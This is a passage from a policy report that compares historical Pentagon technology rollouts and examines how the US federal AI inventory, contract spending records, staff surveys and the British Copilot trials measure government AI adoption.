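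Federal cloud use picked up later. GAO counted 926 FedRAMP authorisations at 24 large agencies in July 2019, up from 390 two years earlier. There is no agreed date at which federal cloud use became widespread, but 2019 is a reasonable choice, which makes the lag about eight years. Although an order started it, this was routine adoption, because the order set deadlines for only three services per agency, and agencies could meet them while leaving nearly everything else where it was.

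### Remote work in spring 2020

About 95,000 Pentagon staff worked remotely before the pandemic, according to *DOD Seeing Enormous Jump in Telework, Remote Collaboration* (Vergun, 2020). After offices emptied in March 2020, connections on the existing network became slow and patchy once more than 100,000 people were logging in from home, according to Singleton (2020), writing for the Sixteenth Air Force.

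On 27 March the Pentagon opened a temporary service, Commercial Virtual Remote, built on Microsoft Office 365. Officials gave user figures on scattered dates:

- On 13 April the Department of Defense reported more than 900,000 accounts and 78,000 active logins that morning. It had added over 250,000 accounts in one day the week before.
- By 16 June more than a million staff were working remotely.
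- By late July the service had more than 3.2 million accounts.

Use grew much more slowly than access. On one morning in mid-April, active logins equaled less than 9% of accounts, though that count misses people who logged in at other times. In July, FedScoop's *DOD working to expand telework to support classified information* reported that more than a million people were using the service, about a third of the number of accounts. The Department of Defense (2020) reported that an official gave the same round figure at a conference later that year.

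The Pentagon could move this fast because it had very little to build. FedTech (2021) reported that the rollout began under an existing contract, with a six-month deployment of Microsoft Teams. According to Windows Central's *U.S. DoD rolls out Microsoft Teams environment* (2020), staff could reach the service from their own devices over commercial networks, which other Teams deployments did not always allow. In return, the Pentagon restricted what information they could share on it. Many people also had no alternative, because most of the department's employees were working from home, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon rolls out remote work environment in record time* (2020).

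Work on security followed the rollout. By July the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, was running "a lot of pilots" to make the emergency service more secure and suitable for more sensitive work, and a permanent service replaced it in 2021. The emergency service had excluded classified work, so this case, the fastest of those considered here, is weak evidence of how quickly a technology can enter a sensitive domain.

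### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

On 17 February 2005, Marine commanders in the field asked for 1,169 "mine resistant ambush protected" vehicles (MRAPs), which have V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from below. Marines in MRAPs were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than those in armoured Humvees, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008).

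The request stalled because the Marine Corps had already chosen a different vehicle. In June 2005 its commandant decided to replace every Humvee in the war zone with a better-armoured model that was already in production. An active production line usually speeds adoption, but here it sped the adoption of a vehicle weaker than the MRAP. In August the staff who handled urgent requests stopped work on the MRAP request and never put it to the council that could have approved it. The inspector general found that the Pentagon had known before 2003 that mines threatened Humvees and that better designs were available.

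The Marine Corps placed its first orders, for 144 mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), in November 2006, 21 months after the request. In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. He had been surprised to learn that bureaucracy had blocked several earlier attempts, according to Defense News' *30 Years*.

Manufacturers had built 1,278 MRAP vehicles by October 2007, when the MRAP reached initial operational capability, and 6,935 by March 2008, according to *Defense Acquisitions*, Sullivan's 2009 testimony on behalf of GAO. After a wait of almost three years, production had risen more than fivefold in five months. The requirement had meanwhile grown from 1,169 vehicles to more than 16,000, much as demand can build up while a technology awaits approval. Deliveries to troops lagged production because the government still had to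 fit radios and other equipment. Factories had built nearly 10,000 vehicles by the end of June 2008, but GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* reports that about 6,600 were in the field by July.

Leaders removed several obstacles at once. The Army secretary waived a restriction on where armour steel could come from, and Congress provided about $22.7 billion. The Pentagon awarded contracts to nine suppliers and ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began. Sullivan thinks the biggest difference from ordinary programmes was that the Pentagon asked only for what existing technology could do. He adds that not every programme can have a top priority rating and nearly unlimited money.

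Because the MRAPs were rushed into service, engineers had to modify designs and fix finished vehicles to correct problems with reliability, handling and safety. The MRAPs performed poorly off-road, so by October 2009 the Pentagon was buying an all-terrain version for Afghanistan. Mechanics had to learn to repair vehicles from several manufacturers, and the services still had no long-term estimate of what the fleet would cost to maintain.

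### Project Maven from 2017 to 2023

Drones over Iraq and Syria recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In April 2017 the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up Project Maven to have software pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage. He wanted the software in use by the end of the year, and analysts in the Middle East began using the first version in December, about eight months after the project was set up.

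Maven had a narrow task, commercial image-recognition methods to build on and a stream of video that already reached analysts. People still had to label images by hand before the software could learn from them. The first version also had to be fixed in the field. Marcus Weisgerber reported in *Defense One* that December that its accuracy rose from about 60% to about 80% in little more than a week, after the team retrained it.

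Maven took much longer to become an established programme. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its staff protested. In 2022 the Pentagon announced that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence services, would take over much of the work. The agency's part of Maven became a programme of record, with a lasting place in the budget, in November 2023. That was six and a half years after Work's order and well before the use of language models in Maven became an issue.

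### What the fast cases have in common

| Case | Route | Start | Wide or lasting use | Cause of delay | Cause of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Routine, after a general policy | February 2011 | About 2019 (8 years) | Old systems still worked; security review was new | Deadlines for three services per agency |
| Remote work | Emergency | 27 March 2020 | July 2020 (4 months) | Overloaded network | Familiar product, existing contract, personal devices allowed |
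| Mine-resistant vehicles | Wartime request, then direct order | Request in February 2005; first orders in November 2006 | July 2008 (41 months from the request, 20 from the first orders) | Staff shelved the request in favour of better-armoured Humvees | Proven designs, top priority, ample money |
| Project Maven | Direct order | April 2017 (first use in December) | November 2023 (6.5 years) | Hand-labelled data; change of contractor and of lead agency | Narrow task, existing video, senior sponsor |

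The Pentagon started from existing technology for remote work, mine-resistant vehicles and the first version of Maven. But agencies could also buy cloud services off the shelf, and the cloud policy came from the White House, so neither an existing product nor a senior sponsor is enough to explain why some technologies were adopted faster than others. Existing networks helped Maven but were the main obstacle to remote work until the Pentagon found a way around them.

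A more convincing difference is how much harm came from doing nothing. In 2011 an agency that ignored the cloud could keep using its old machines for years. In March 2020 many staff could not work at all without a new service, and in Iraq the old vehicles were getting people killed. Leaders facing those consequences were willing to waive rules and spend money.

This explanation is incomplete, because access to GenAI.mil spread widely within months even though no emergency had closed the offices and analysts could still write reports without a chatbot. A ready service and an order to open it seem to be enough to spread access. It is doubtful that they are enough for integration, since Maven had a determined sponsor and a working tool within a year but still took until 2023 to become a lasting programme.

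The fast rollouts mostly postponed work rather than avoiding it. The Pentagon strengthened the security of remote work after introducing it, and repaired vehicles after buying them. Postponing such work could be more dangerous with AI in a sensitive domain, where the risks begin with the first use.

### How far four cases can be trusted

People remember these cases because something unusual happened in them. The mine-resistant vehicles became well known first as a scandal and then as a success, but the request for them was one of many. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported that Marines submitted 113 urgent requests between January 2005 and August 2006, of which naval auditors examined 29. The auditors concluded that the process's effectiveness "could not be measured", according to POGO's *Government Audit Marine Corps Rapid Acquisition System Not Effective*. This record therefore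 doesn't show how often an ignored request later led to a rush, so the vehicles only weakly support Vaintrob's argument, even though they fit it well.

Failed rollouts are even harder to find, because an office that quietly stops using a tool has little reason to publish the date. The national studies also lack data on failures. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that had spread widely in rich and poor countries, so their lags describe only technologies that succeeded. Planners can use such figures to estimate how long successful adoption takes, but not how likely it is.

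### A starting estimate

Adoption time is best measured from the decision to adopt, with the wait for that decision treated separately because that wait is so unpredictable. Deasy's department opened its service within weeks of the emergency, while the Marines waited 21 months for a first order.

The remote-work case suggests that when staff already know the product and the data are not very sensitive, access takes a few weeks and regular large-scale use takes about four months. When a direct order covers work that needs new equipment, labelled data or secure hosting, a reasonable guess is 8 to 11 months until first use, based on Maven and the mine-resistant vehicles. GPT-4o's approval for secret networks took about as long. Wide or lasting use would follow between 20 months and six and a half years after the decision. Cloud computing suggests that routine adoption, without an emergency or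 sustained pressure from above, takes about eight years.

These ranges rest on one or two cases each, so a planner should replace them as soon as local figures exist.

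## What inventories and contract records count

American officials already keep two sets of figures that could improve on those rough ranges. Civilian agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and federal contract records show what the government agreed to buy and for how much. Both have grown very fast, but neither measures how much staff use AI.

### How the federal inventory works

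President Trump ordered the inventory in December 2020, and Congress made it law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and operate, issues the instructions. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit their inventories by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026.

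The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, so it does not count the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, which has more than a million users. Civilian agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, along with most basic and applied research, and they may withhold uses that the law protects from disclosure. The inventory therefore covers some sensitive domains, such as federal policing and border control, but not military operations or intelligence.

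OMB defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to do an agency's work. Each use case takes up one line in the inventory, whether two people use the tool or a whole department relies on it. OMB's form has no field for how many people use the tool or how often. Agencies list a use case as soon as they start to develop or buy it, keep it listed through its pilot and working life, and list it once more after they drop it.

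Agencies may also report 20 common uses of commercial AI as a group. These include drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code and managing the security controls on information systems. An agency certifies once that it does these things, and only a high-impact use needs its own entry. This saves a lot of paperwork but leaves much of what staff do with chatbots out of the main count.

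### Why 2025 has two growth rates

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reporting agencies | about 700 | 1,757, later 2,133 | 3,611 |
| The 11 agencies GAO studied | 571 | 1,110 | – |
| Generative AI at those 11 agencies | 32 | 282 | – |
| Uses under stricter risk rules | – | 351 | 445 |

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reported that the total rose about 105% in 2025, from 1,757 to 3,611. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the rise at nearly 70%. Both used the same 2025 total but different totals for 2024. The first consolidated list for 2024, which the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* dates to 16 December 2024, had 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. After OMB added lists from several agencies that had missed the deadline, the 2024 total came to 2,133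 uses from 41 agencies, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

The lower rate is better because it compares two nearly complete lists. The correction also shows that the total may have little to do with use, since late paperwork raised the 2024 count by 21% without anyone starting to use anything new.

NASA's figures distort even the lower rate. The agency listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that it had not greatly changed its use of AI and had begun to report research and development that it previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total rose by about 51%. The Department of Energy's total more than quadrupled to 340, and excluding it as well lowers the rise to about 40%. Energy's increase may be real, but the department's totals have changed before when OMB clarified what counts as research. Valerie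 Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the government's growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoids one of these problems by comparing the same 11 agencies in 2023 and 2024. Their AI uses nearly doubled, from 571 to 1,110, and their uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose almost ninefold, from 32 to 282. The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for 109 of the 250 additional generative uses, based on agency figures in FedScoop's *Generative AI use is ‘escalating rapidly’ in federal agencies, GAO finds*.

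The ninefold rise is better evidence of interest than of use. In 2024, 159 of the 282 generative uses were still proposed, being developed or being bought, and 61% of all 282 were for internal support work such as improving written communications. The auditors had to identify the generative AI entries themselves by picking likely ones from names and summaries and asking the agencies to check them, which the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) didn't do in time. The auditors also found duplicates and empty fields, and considered the data reliable enough only for a general overview.

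The 2025 list also mixes plans with working tools. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register that reproduces OMB's data, shows 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. The other 338 have no stage listed. Global Government Forum counts 1,818 uses as "deployed or piloted", a figure that matches the data only if it includes those 338 blanks. Agencies clearly described 1,040 uses, or 29% of the list, as deployed. This difference matters when reading headlines such as *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026), which describes all 367 of the VA's entries as operating.

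As of early October, OMB does not appear to have published a consolidated inventory for 2026. NASA's *AI Inventory* page mentions an update sent to OMB "for 2026", but this may be the 2025 list, which agencies published in January 2026. OMB released the 2025 totals in April 2026. On the same schedule, the next totals would arrive in spring 2027, leaving a gap of about a year in which a diffusion event could begin and end.

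### High-impact uses and who has them

The inventory's high-impact category comes closest to a count of sensitive uses. It covers uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, their access to services such as housing or credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. Agencies must test these systems before deploying them, assess their effects, monitor them and provide a way to appeal.

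Of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025, the VA had 215, almost half. The Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Energy followed. NASA had one, and Health and Human Services listed very few despite having the longest inventory. The VA's high-impact uses include software that helps review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. By April 2026 the VA had 90 high-impact uses deployed, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the safety requirements.

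A medical tool in a veterans' hospital can do grave harm, but its use there is little guide to AI in policing or intelligence. The law enforcement entries are more relevant, and Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) counts 170 at the Justice Department and 86 at Homeland Security. It is hard to tell how quickly these uses accumulated. The Justice Department listed 241 uses of all kinds in 2024, up 1,507% from the year before, but it described that inventory as providing more information about more uses, so some of the rise may reflect fuller reporting. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, was in the 2023 inventory but not the 2024 one, which doesn't by itself show whether the FBI stopped using the software.

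The high-impact count also depends on the definition. The Biden administration's stricter rules applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety, and 351 uses met that test in 2024. The Trump administration replaced it with a test of whether the AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the flag and 32 lost it, including nine Justice Department uses for law enforcement. One of the 32 sorts threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

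That reason is easy to give, because a person nearly always makes the final decision. An officer who reads only the ten threats the software ranks highest makes every decision herself, but the software determines which threats she never sees. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Agencies placed 110 uses in a new class for those that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not.

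The definition of high-impact AI was still changing in the summer of 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. An agency that follows this advice could use more AI in hiring and report fewer high-impact uses. A month later, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) told the SBA to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

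Brookings found that the inventory entries for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required details about managing risk. Some agencies, including the VA, filled in the missing fields around an April 2026 deadline. A blank field leaves outsiders unable to check whether the agency skipped a test.

### When the count and the use move apart

A hypothetical border agency lists ten AI tools, which 2,000 of its staff use every week. The next year, new guidance requires it to list eight research projects that were already running, and it adds six tools it plans to buy. The count rises from 10 to 24, but the number of staff who use AI every week is still 2,000.

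In the third year the agency abandons the six planned tools, which stay on the list as retired. It also gives all its staff a chatbot for drafting and summarising, and 15,000 of them soon use it every week. Drafting and summarising are on OMB's list of common uses, so the agency certifies them collectively and its count stays at 24. The next year the six retired entries drop off the list and the count falls to 18, although more people may be using AI than before.

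The real inventory has examples of both problems. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the SBA used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans from at least 2021 but did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. For five years, the agency was using AI while its public count was zero or missing. Its internal list for 2024 had 21 uses, but its officials told GAO that every one was "either decommissioned, never deployed, or paused" as of March 2025.

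Chatbots are the clearest case of use that the count misses. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported giving at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. This is more useful than the total of 3,611 for planning for rapid diffusion, because it includes a number of people. But it measures access, and staff surveys are a better source on how many of those employees use the chatbot regularly. According to Brookings, the inventory also leaves out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, introduced into agencies.

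The form has fields for each use's stage and the date it started operating or entered a pilot, which would allow a better measure than the total. An analyst could count only deployed uses by starting month, leave out research, and follow one agency at a time. That would remove most of the NASA effect and the planned tools. It would not show the number of users, and it would work only where agencies had filled in the fields.

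Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, Britain's central government departments publish a record in a public register for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The register would normally exclude a chatbot that officials use only for drafting, as well as many of the research projects on NASA's list. It is therefore closer to the American high-impact list than to the full American inventory, and any difference between the two countries' totals would mostly reflect their different rules.

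### Money committed and money allowed

Contract records have the large advantage of including the Pentagon. They give two values for each contract. The obligated value is the money the government has legally committed. The potential value is the most it could spend if it used every option and placed every order the contract allows.

The best-known figure on military AI spending is the potential value of contracts. In the Brookings study *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The potential value of the Pentagon's matching contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion, about sixteenfold. TIME reported that the committed amounts in the same study rose from $190 million to $557 million, nearly threefold.

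Almost all of the difference comes from one type of contract. In the later period, agencies across the government awarded 226 contracts with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each. Together these allow up to $4.14 billion of spending, compared with a rise of $4.21 billion in the potential value of all federal AI contracts. The government had not yet committed money under any of them. Larson and colleagues suspect that officials set each maximum at the largest amount they were authorised to sign for, so that they could place orders later. The sixteenfold rise therefore indicates how much the Pentagon wanted to be able to buy rather than how much it had bought.

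The claim that this happened in one year is also doubtful. The 2024 study compares the five years up to August 2022 with the year that followed. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, dates the second batch of contracts from January 2022 to September 2023, about 20 months. It is also unclear whether the later totals include the older contracts. The 2024 study found 489 new contracts in the whole government but gives 657 for the Pentagon alone, so at least the Pentagon figure must include old ones.

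Even with these uncertainties, the Pentagon's new commitments grew very fast, though from a small base. The earlier $190 million was spread over about five years, and the later commitments over 20 months at most. The yearly rate of new commitments rose somewhere between sixfold and fifteenfold, depending on the dates and on whether the later total includes the older contracts.

The 2026 update has much larger numbers for the government as a whole:

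| Contracts dated | Number | Committed | Potential | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The Pentagon accounts for $90.7 billion of the latest potential value, or 98.9%. Committed money grew more than tenfold between the second and third periods, but the third period was about 50% longer, so the yearly rate grew about sevenfold. The committed share has fallen with each study, making the headline totals a steadily worse guide to spending. Even specialists can easily confuse the two values. A later Brookings article says committed money rose "from $355 million to $7.2 billion" between 2024 and 2026, but $355 million is the potential value from the first period.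 The committed figure for the second period was $675 million.

Keyword searches count some contracts that don't involve AI and miss some that do. Suppliers have a commercial reason to mention AI when describing ordinary software, while an office that buys a word processor with a built-in chatbot may not mention AI at all. If contracting officers switch to the term "Super Intelligence" and researchers don't add it to their search, military AI spending will seem to collapse. The amount spent also doesn't indicate the level of use. A $50 million research contract may produce nothing an analyst ever uses, while a cheap licence can give a whole department access within days.

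## What surveys and workplace trials show about use

Surveys fill part of the gap left by inventories and contract records, because pollsters can ask staff directly how often they use AI. The best recent figures for American public employees come from the polling company Gallup. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43% of these employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024. Only 21% used it a few times a week or more, so about half of the users used it less often than that.

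Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling and weights the answers to match the adult population. Respondents report how often they use AI in their role by choosing from seven answers between "daily" and "never", according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). More than 22,000 workers took part in autumn 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but only some were public employees, so small differences between sectors deserve little weight. Gallup's figure for all workers that quarter was 46%, higher than the figures for both the public sector and the private sector (41%), so the split by sector must leave some workers out or use a different base.

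Managers' support seems to matter more for how often employees use AI than for whether they use it at all. In public bodies that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with supportive managers used it frequently, against 37% of those without. For any use at all, the shares were 88% and 78%. This is only a correlation, and managers may be more supportive of AI where it suits the work. Makridis adds that many employees with access don't use AI because they can't see how it applies to their job.

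Britain's Civil Service People Survey for 2025 was much larger, with answers from 343,961 officials in 102 bodies, but its question was less useful. Officials were asked how much time they thought AI had saved them. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that 27% said it saved them an hour or more a week. The share was 57% at the science and technology department and 48% at the Foreign Office. The 27% can't be compared with Gallup's 21% because it excludes officials who use a chatbot every day but save less than an hour a week.

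### Why industry surveys give higher figures

Consultancies and suppliers publish much higher numbers. In a survey for Google's public-sector business, close to 90% of 250 federal IT leaders and "influencers" said their agencies had adopted AI or planned to, according to ExecutiveGov's *Google Public Sector Survey Highlights AI Usage, Barriers Across Federal Agencies*.

In August 2025, the consultancy EY surveyed 200 federal IT decision-makers and influencers involved in AI or cybersecurity. EY (2026) asked which cybersecurity tasks their organisation used AI for, and only 5% said none. On another question, 29% said their organisation was not yet using AI or machine learning to support cybersecurity, 53% said it was doing so in limited pilots, and 12% reported wide deployment. Adoption could therefore be reported as 95%, 65% or 12%, depending on which question is used and whether pilots count.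 Much of this AI is software that detects threats and anomalies, which an organisation can run without its staff using a chatbot.

Surveys probably overstate AI use most when they ask whether the organisation uses it instead of whether the respondent does. In 2024 an Australian union, the Community and Public Sector Union, asked public servants both questions. More than 40% knew of AI in their workplace, but 12% used it in their own daily work. If one team in a department of 5,000 is piloting an AI tool, every IT manager there can truthfully report that the department uses AI.

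Seniority also affects survey results. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by Penta Group, an advisory firm, of 2,060 American policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, in which six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. These people mostly read and write, which is what chatbots do best, so their answers may be accurate and still be a poor guide to how much border officers or prison staff use AI. Firms that sell AI or advice about it have a reason to publicise high numbers, but the choice of respondents and questions can explain most of the difference even if everyone answered honestly.

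### The British Copilot trials

Trials have an advantage over surveys because the software records some of the use. The largest trial in Britain gave 20,000 government employees a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 in 12 organisations, including the Home Office and the Foreign Office. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that adoption reached 83% in October and stayed at around 80%.

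That near-universal figure counts anyone who used the tool even once in the previous 30 days as active. The Department for Business and Trade, which took part with 1,000 licences, published stricter measures in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025).

| Measure | Share of licence holders | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Used Copilot in the past 30 days | about 80% | All 12 organisations |
| Used Copilot in an average week | 64% | Business and Trade |
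| Used Copilot on an average working day | 30% | Business and Trade |

Licence holders at Business and Trade averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. Staff on leave or off sick count as inactive in these figures, so the rates for people at work were somewhat higher. Even so, a department could report that either 80% or 30% of the same staff were users.

The trial also shows how quickly an office tool can spread once licences are issued. Earlier pilots in these organisations had at most 300 licences, but each organisation committed to at least 1,000 for this trial. Use of Copilot therefore probably rose severalfold within weeks. Whether that was a diffusion event at the Home Office depends on what staff there used Copilot for. Across the trial, the most popular uses were in Teams meetings and e-mail.

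The best-known result is that Copilot saved users 26 minutes a day. Near the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked participants to pick a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. The trial had no comparison group and nobody timed the work, but UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025) reports that a minister told Parliament the findings came from a "robust methodology".

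The people who answered were also unusually heavy users. Around a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month, yet only 2% of the 7,115 respondents said they had not used Copilot. If the nearly 13,000 who didn't respond had saved no time, the average would fall from 26 minutes to about 9. That assumption is too harsh, since many of them did use the tool, but it shows how much the average depends on who replied.

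Business and Trade tried to check such claims. It gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, then asked everyone to keep a diary for a week in November. It received 300 usable diaries. Volunteers wrote 82% of them, so they responded at about twice the rate of the randomly chosen staff. For each task, people recorded how long it took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it.

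The department then made an adjustment that most evaluations omit, counting time as lost if someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. Drafting documents had the largest remaining saving, at 1.3 hours, while using Copilot to schedule meetings or generate images took more time than it saved.

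Researchers watched six Copilot users and five non-users do assigned tasks, and a second analyst scored the results without knowing who had produced them.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing e-mails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
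| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few for firm conclusions, and differences in skill could explain some of the gaps. But the data analysis results contradict the diaries, in which people reported that Copilot saved them time. The department found that staff liked the tool and felt faster at written work. It found no robust evidence that the saved time made anyone more productive, although it collected little data on that question. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement either.

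The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) came closest to a proper comparison. It gave out 3,549 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences between October 2024 and March 2025, and surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared the two groups, adjusting for differences in age, job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

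This is the most credible of the British averages, but it still relies on self-reports. Staff volunteered or were nominated for licences, and nobody measured their work before the trial. Any remaining bias probably makes the saving look larger, because keen people were more likely to seek a licence. The trial covered only head-office work and left out front-line staff, such as those in job centres.

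When Australia's government tested the same product across its agencies, they started at different stages, used different versions because Microsoft kept updating the software, and in some cases disabled features, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. An average across such a trial combines results from different versions and feature sets, and an agency that switches off a feature for security reasons can't assume that its staff will get the benefits reported elsewhere. The trial's measure of productivity also relied on participants' own estimates.

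### Unapproved use of public chatbots

Official trials leave out staff who use public chatbots without permission, a practice often called shadow AI. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers told Deloitte they had used an AI tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* reports that two in three office professionals surveyed by the software company PagerDuty admitted knowingly using tools that company policy did not allow. Part of the gap is probably because PagerDuty surveyed office workers, while Deloitte surveyed workers in general. Neither figure is specific to officials.

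The surveys agree more on why people use unapproved tools. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) describes a poll by the firm TrustedTech in which people kept using them because their employer's tools didn't meet their needs or their employer provided none. In that poll, 65% of decision-makers used unapproved tools, compared with 31% of other employees. Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* cites another survey in which 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if the company offered no approved option.

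The best-documented government case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Politico reported in January 2026 that he had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The files were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off several automated warnings, according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm.

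He had permission to use ChatGPT. CISA told Coyer, for *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives*, that it blocked the tool for other staff but had given him a temporary exception. The dispute is about what he put into it. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to him on 5 February to ask whether the reports were accurate, which documents he had uploaded, whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them, and why he had sought permission.

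Those questions show why public chatbots are a security problem even when the files are not secret. Once an official pastes in a document, the company has a copy that the agency doesn't control and may not be able to get deleted. A foreign service that broke into the company, or into the official's personal account, could read it. CISA had warnings to investigate, but an agency would have no trace to find if an official photographed a page with a personal phone and uploaded it from home.

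Unapproved use is also one of the few direct signs of unmet demand. An agency that blocks chatbots can count how many different employees try to reach them each week and compare the total with the size of its workforce. This will undercount demand because it misses personal devices and staff who obey the rules. The count can also mislead if the approved tool is poor. PagerDuty's respondents often preferred their favourite chatbot to the one their company supplied, so an agency that introduces a poor tool may see little new use while unapproved use continues.

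Secret use also makes the official count overstate the increase in use when a ban ends. If 15% of staff secretly used public chatbots during the ban and 25% use the official one a month after it opens, real use may have risen by only ten percentage points. Moving the secret users to an approved tool still improves security.

### What surveys and trials miss

None of these sources measures AI use on classified work. Gallup reports on the public sector as a whole, and the British trials tested office software on administrative tasks. In EY's sample, 40% of respondents worked in defence or intelligence, but only 4% of that group, about three people, came from intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies may keep good records of their own use, but outsiders can't check them.

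People may also give cautious answers. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Deloitte found many workers secretive about AI because they feared managers would conclude it could do their jobs. An intelligence officer who has broken a security rule has a much stronger reason to keep quiet, since admitting it could mean losing a clearance. Other people don't know they are using AI because suppliers increasingly build it into ordinary business software, as Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins University said about Gallup's figures in WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*. Both problems make surveys understate use, while trials overstate it because enthusiasts are more likely to respond.

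The most serious omission is AI's effect on decisions. Trials measure time saved because staff can estimate it, but an analyst who summarises a file in a third of the time may also leave out an essential sentence. Users are badly placed to report such errors. At Business and Trade, 22% of diarists had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact and 43% had not, but it is unknown how many of the 43% missed it. Penta came closer to measuring the effect on decisions by asking policymakers what shapes their opinions. The share who said that AI informs their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. These answers reflect what policymakers believe about their own thinking and don't show whether their judgements improved.

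## The US military from late 2025 to the end of 2026

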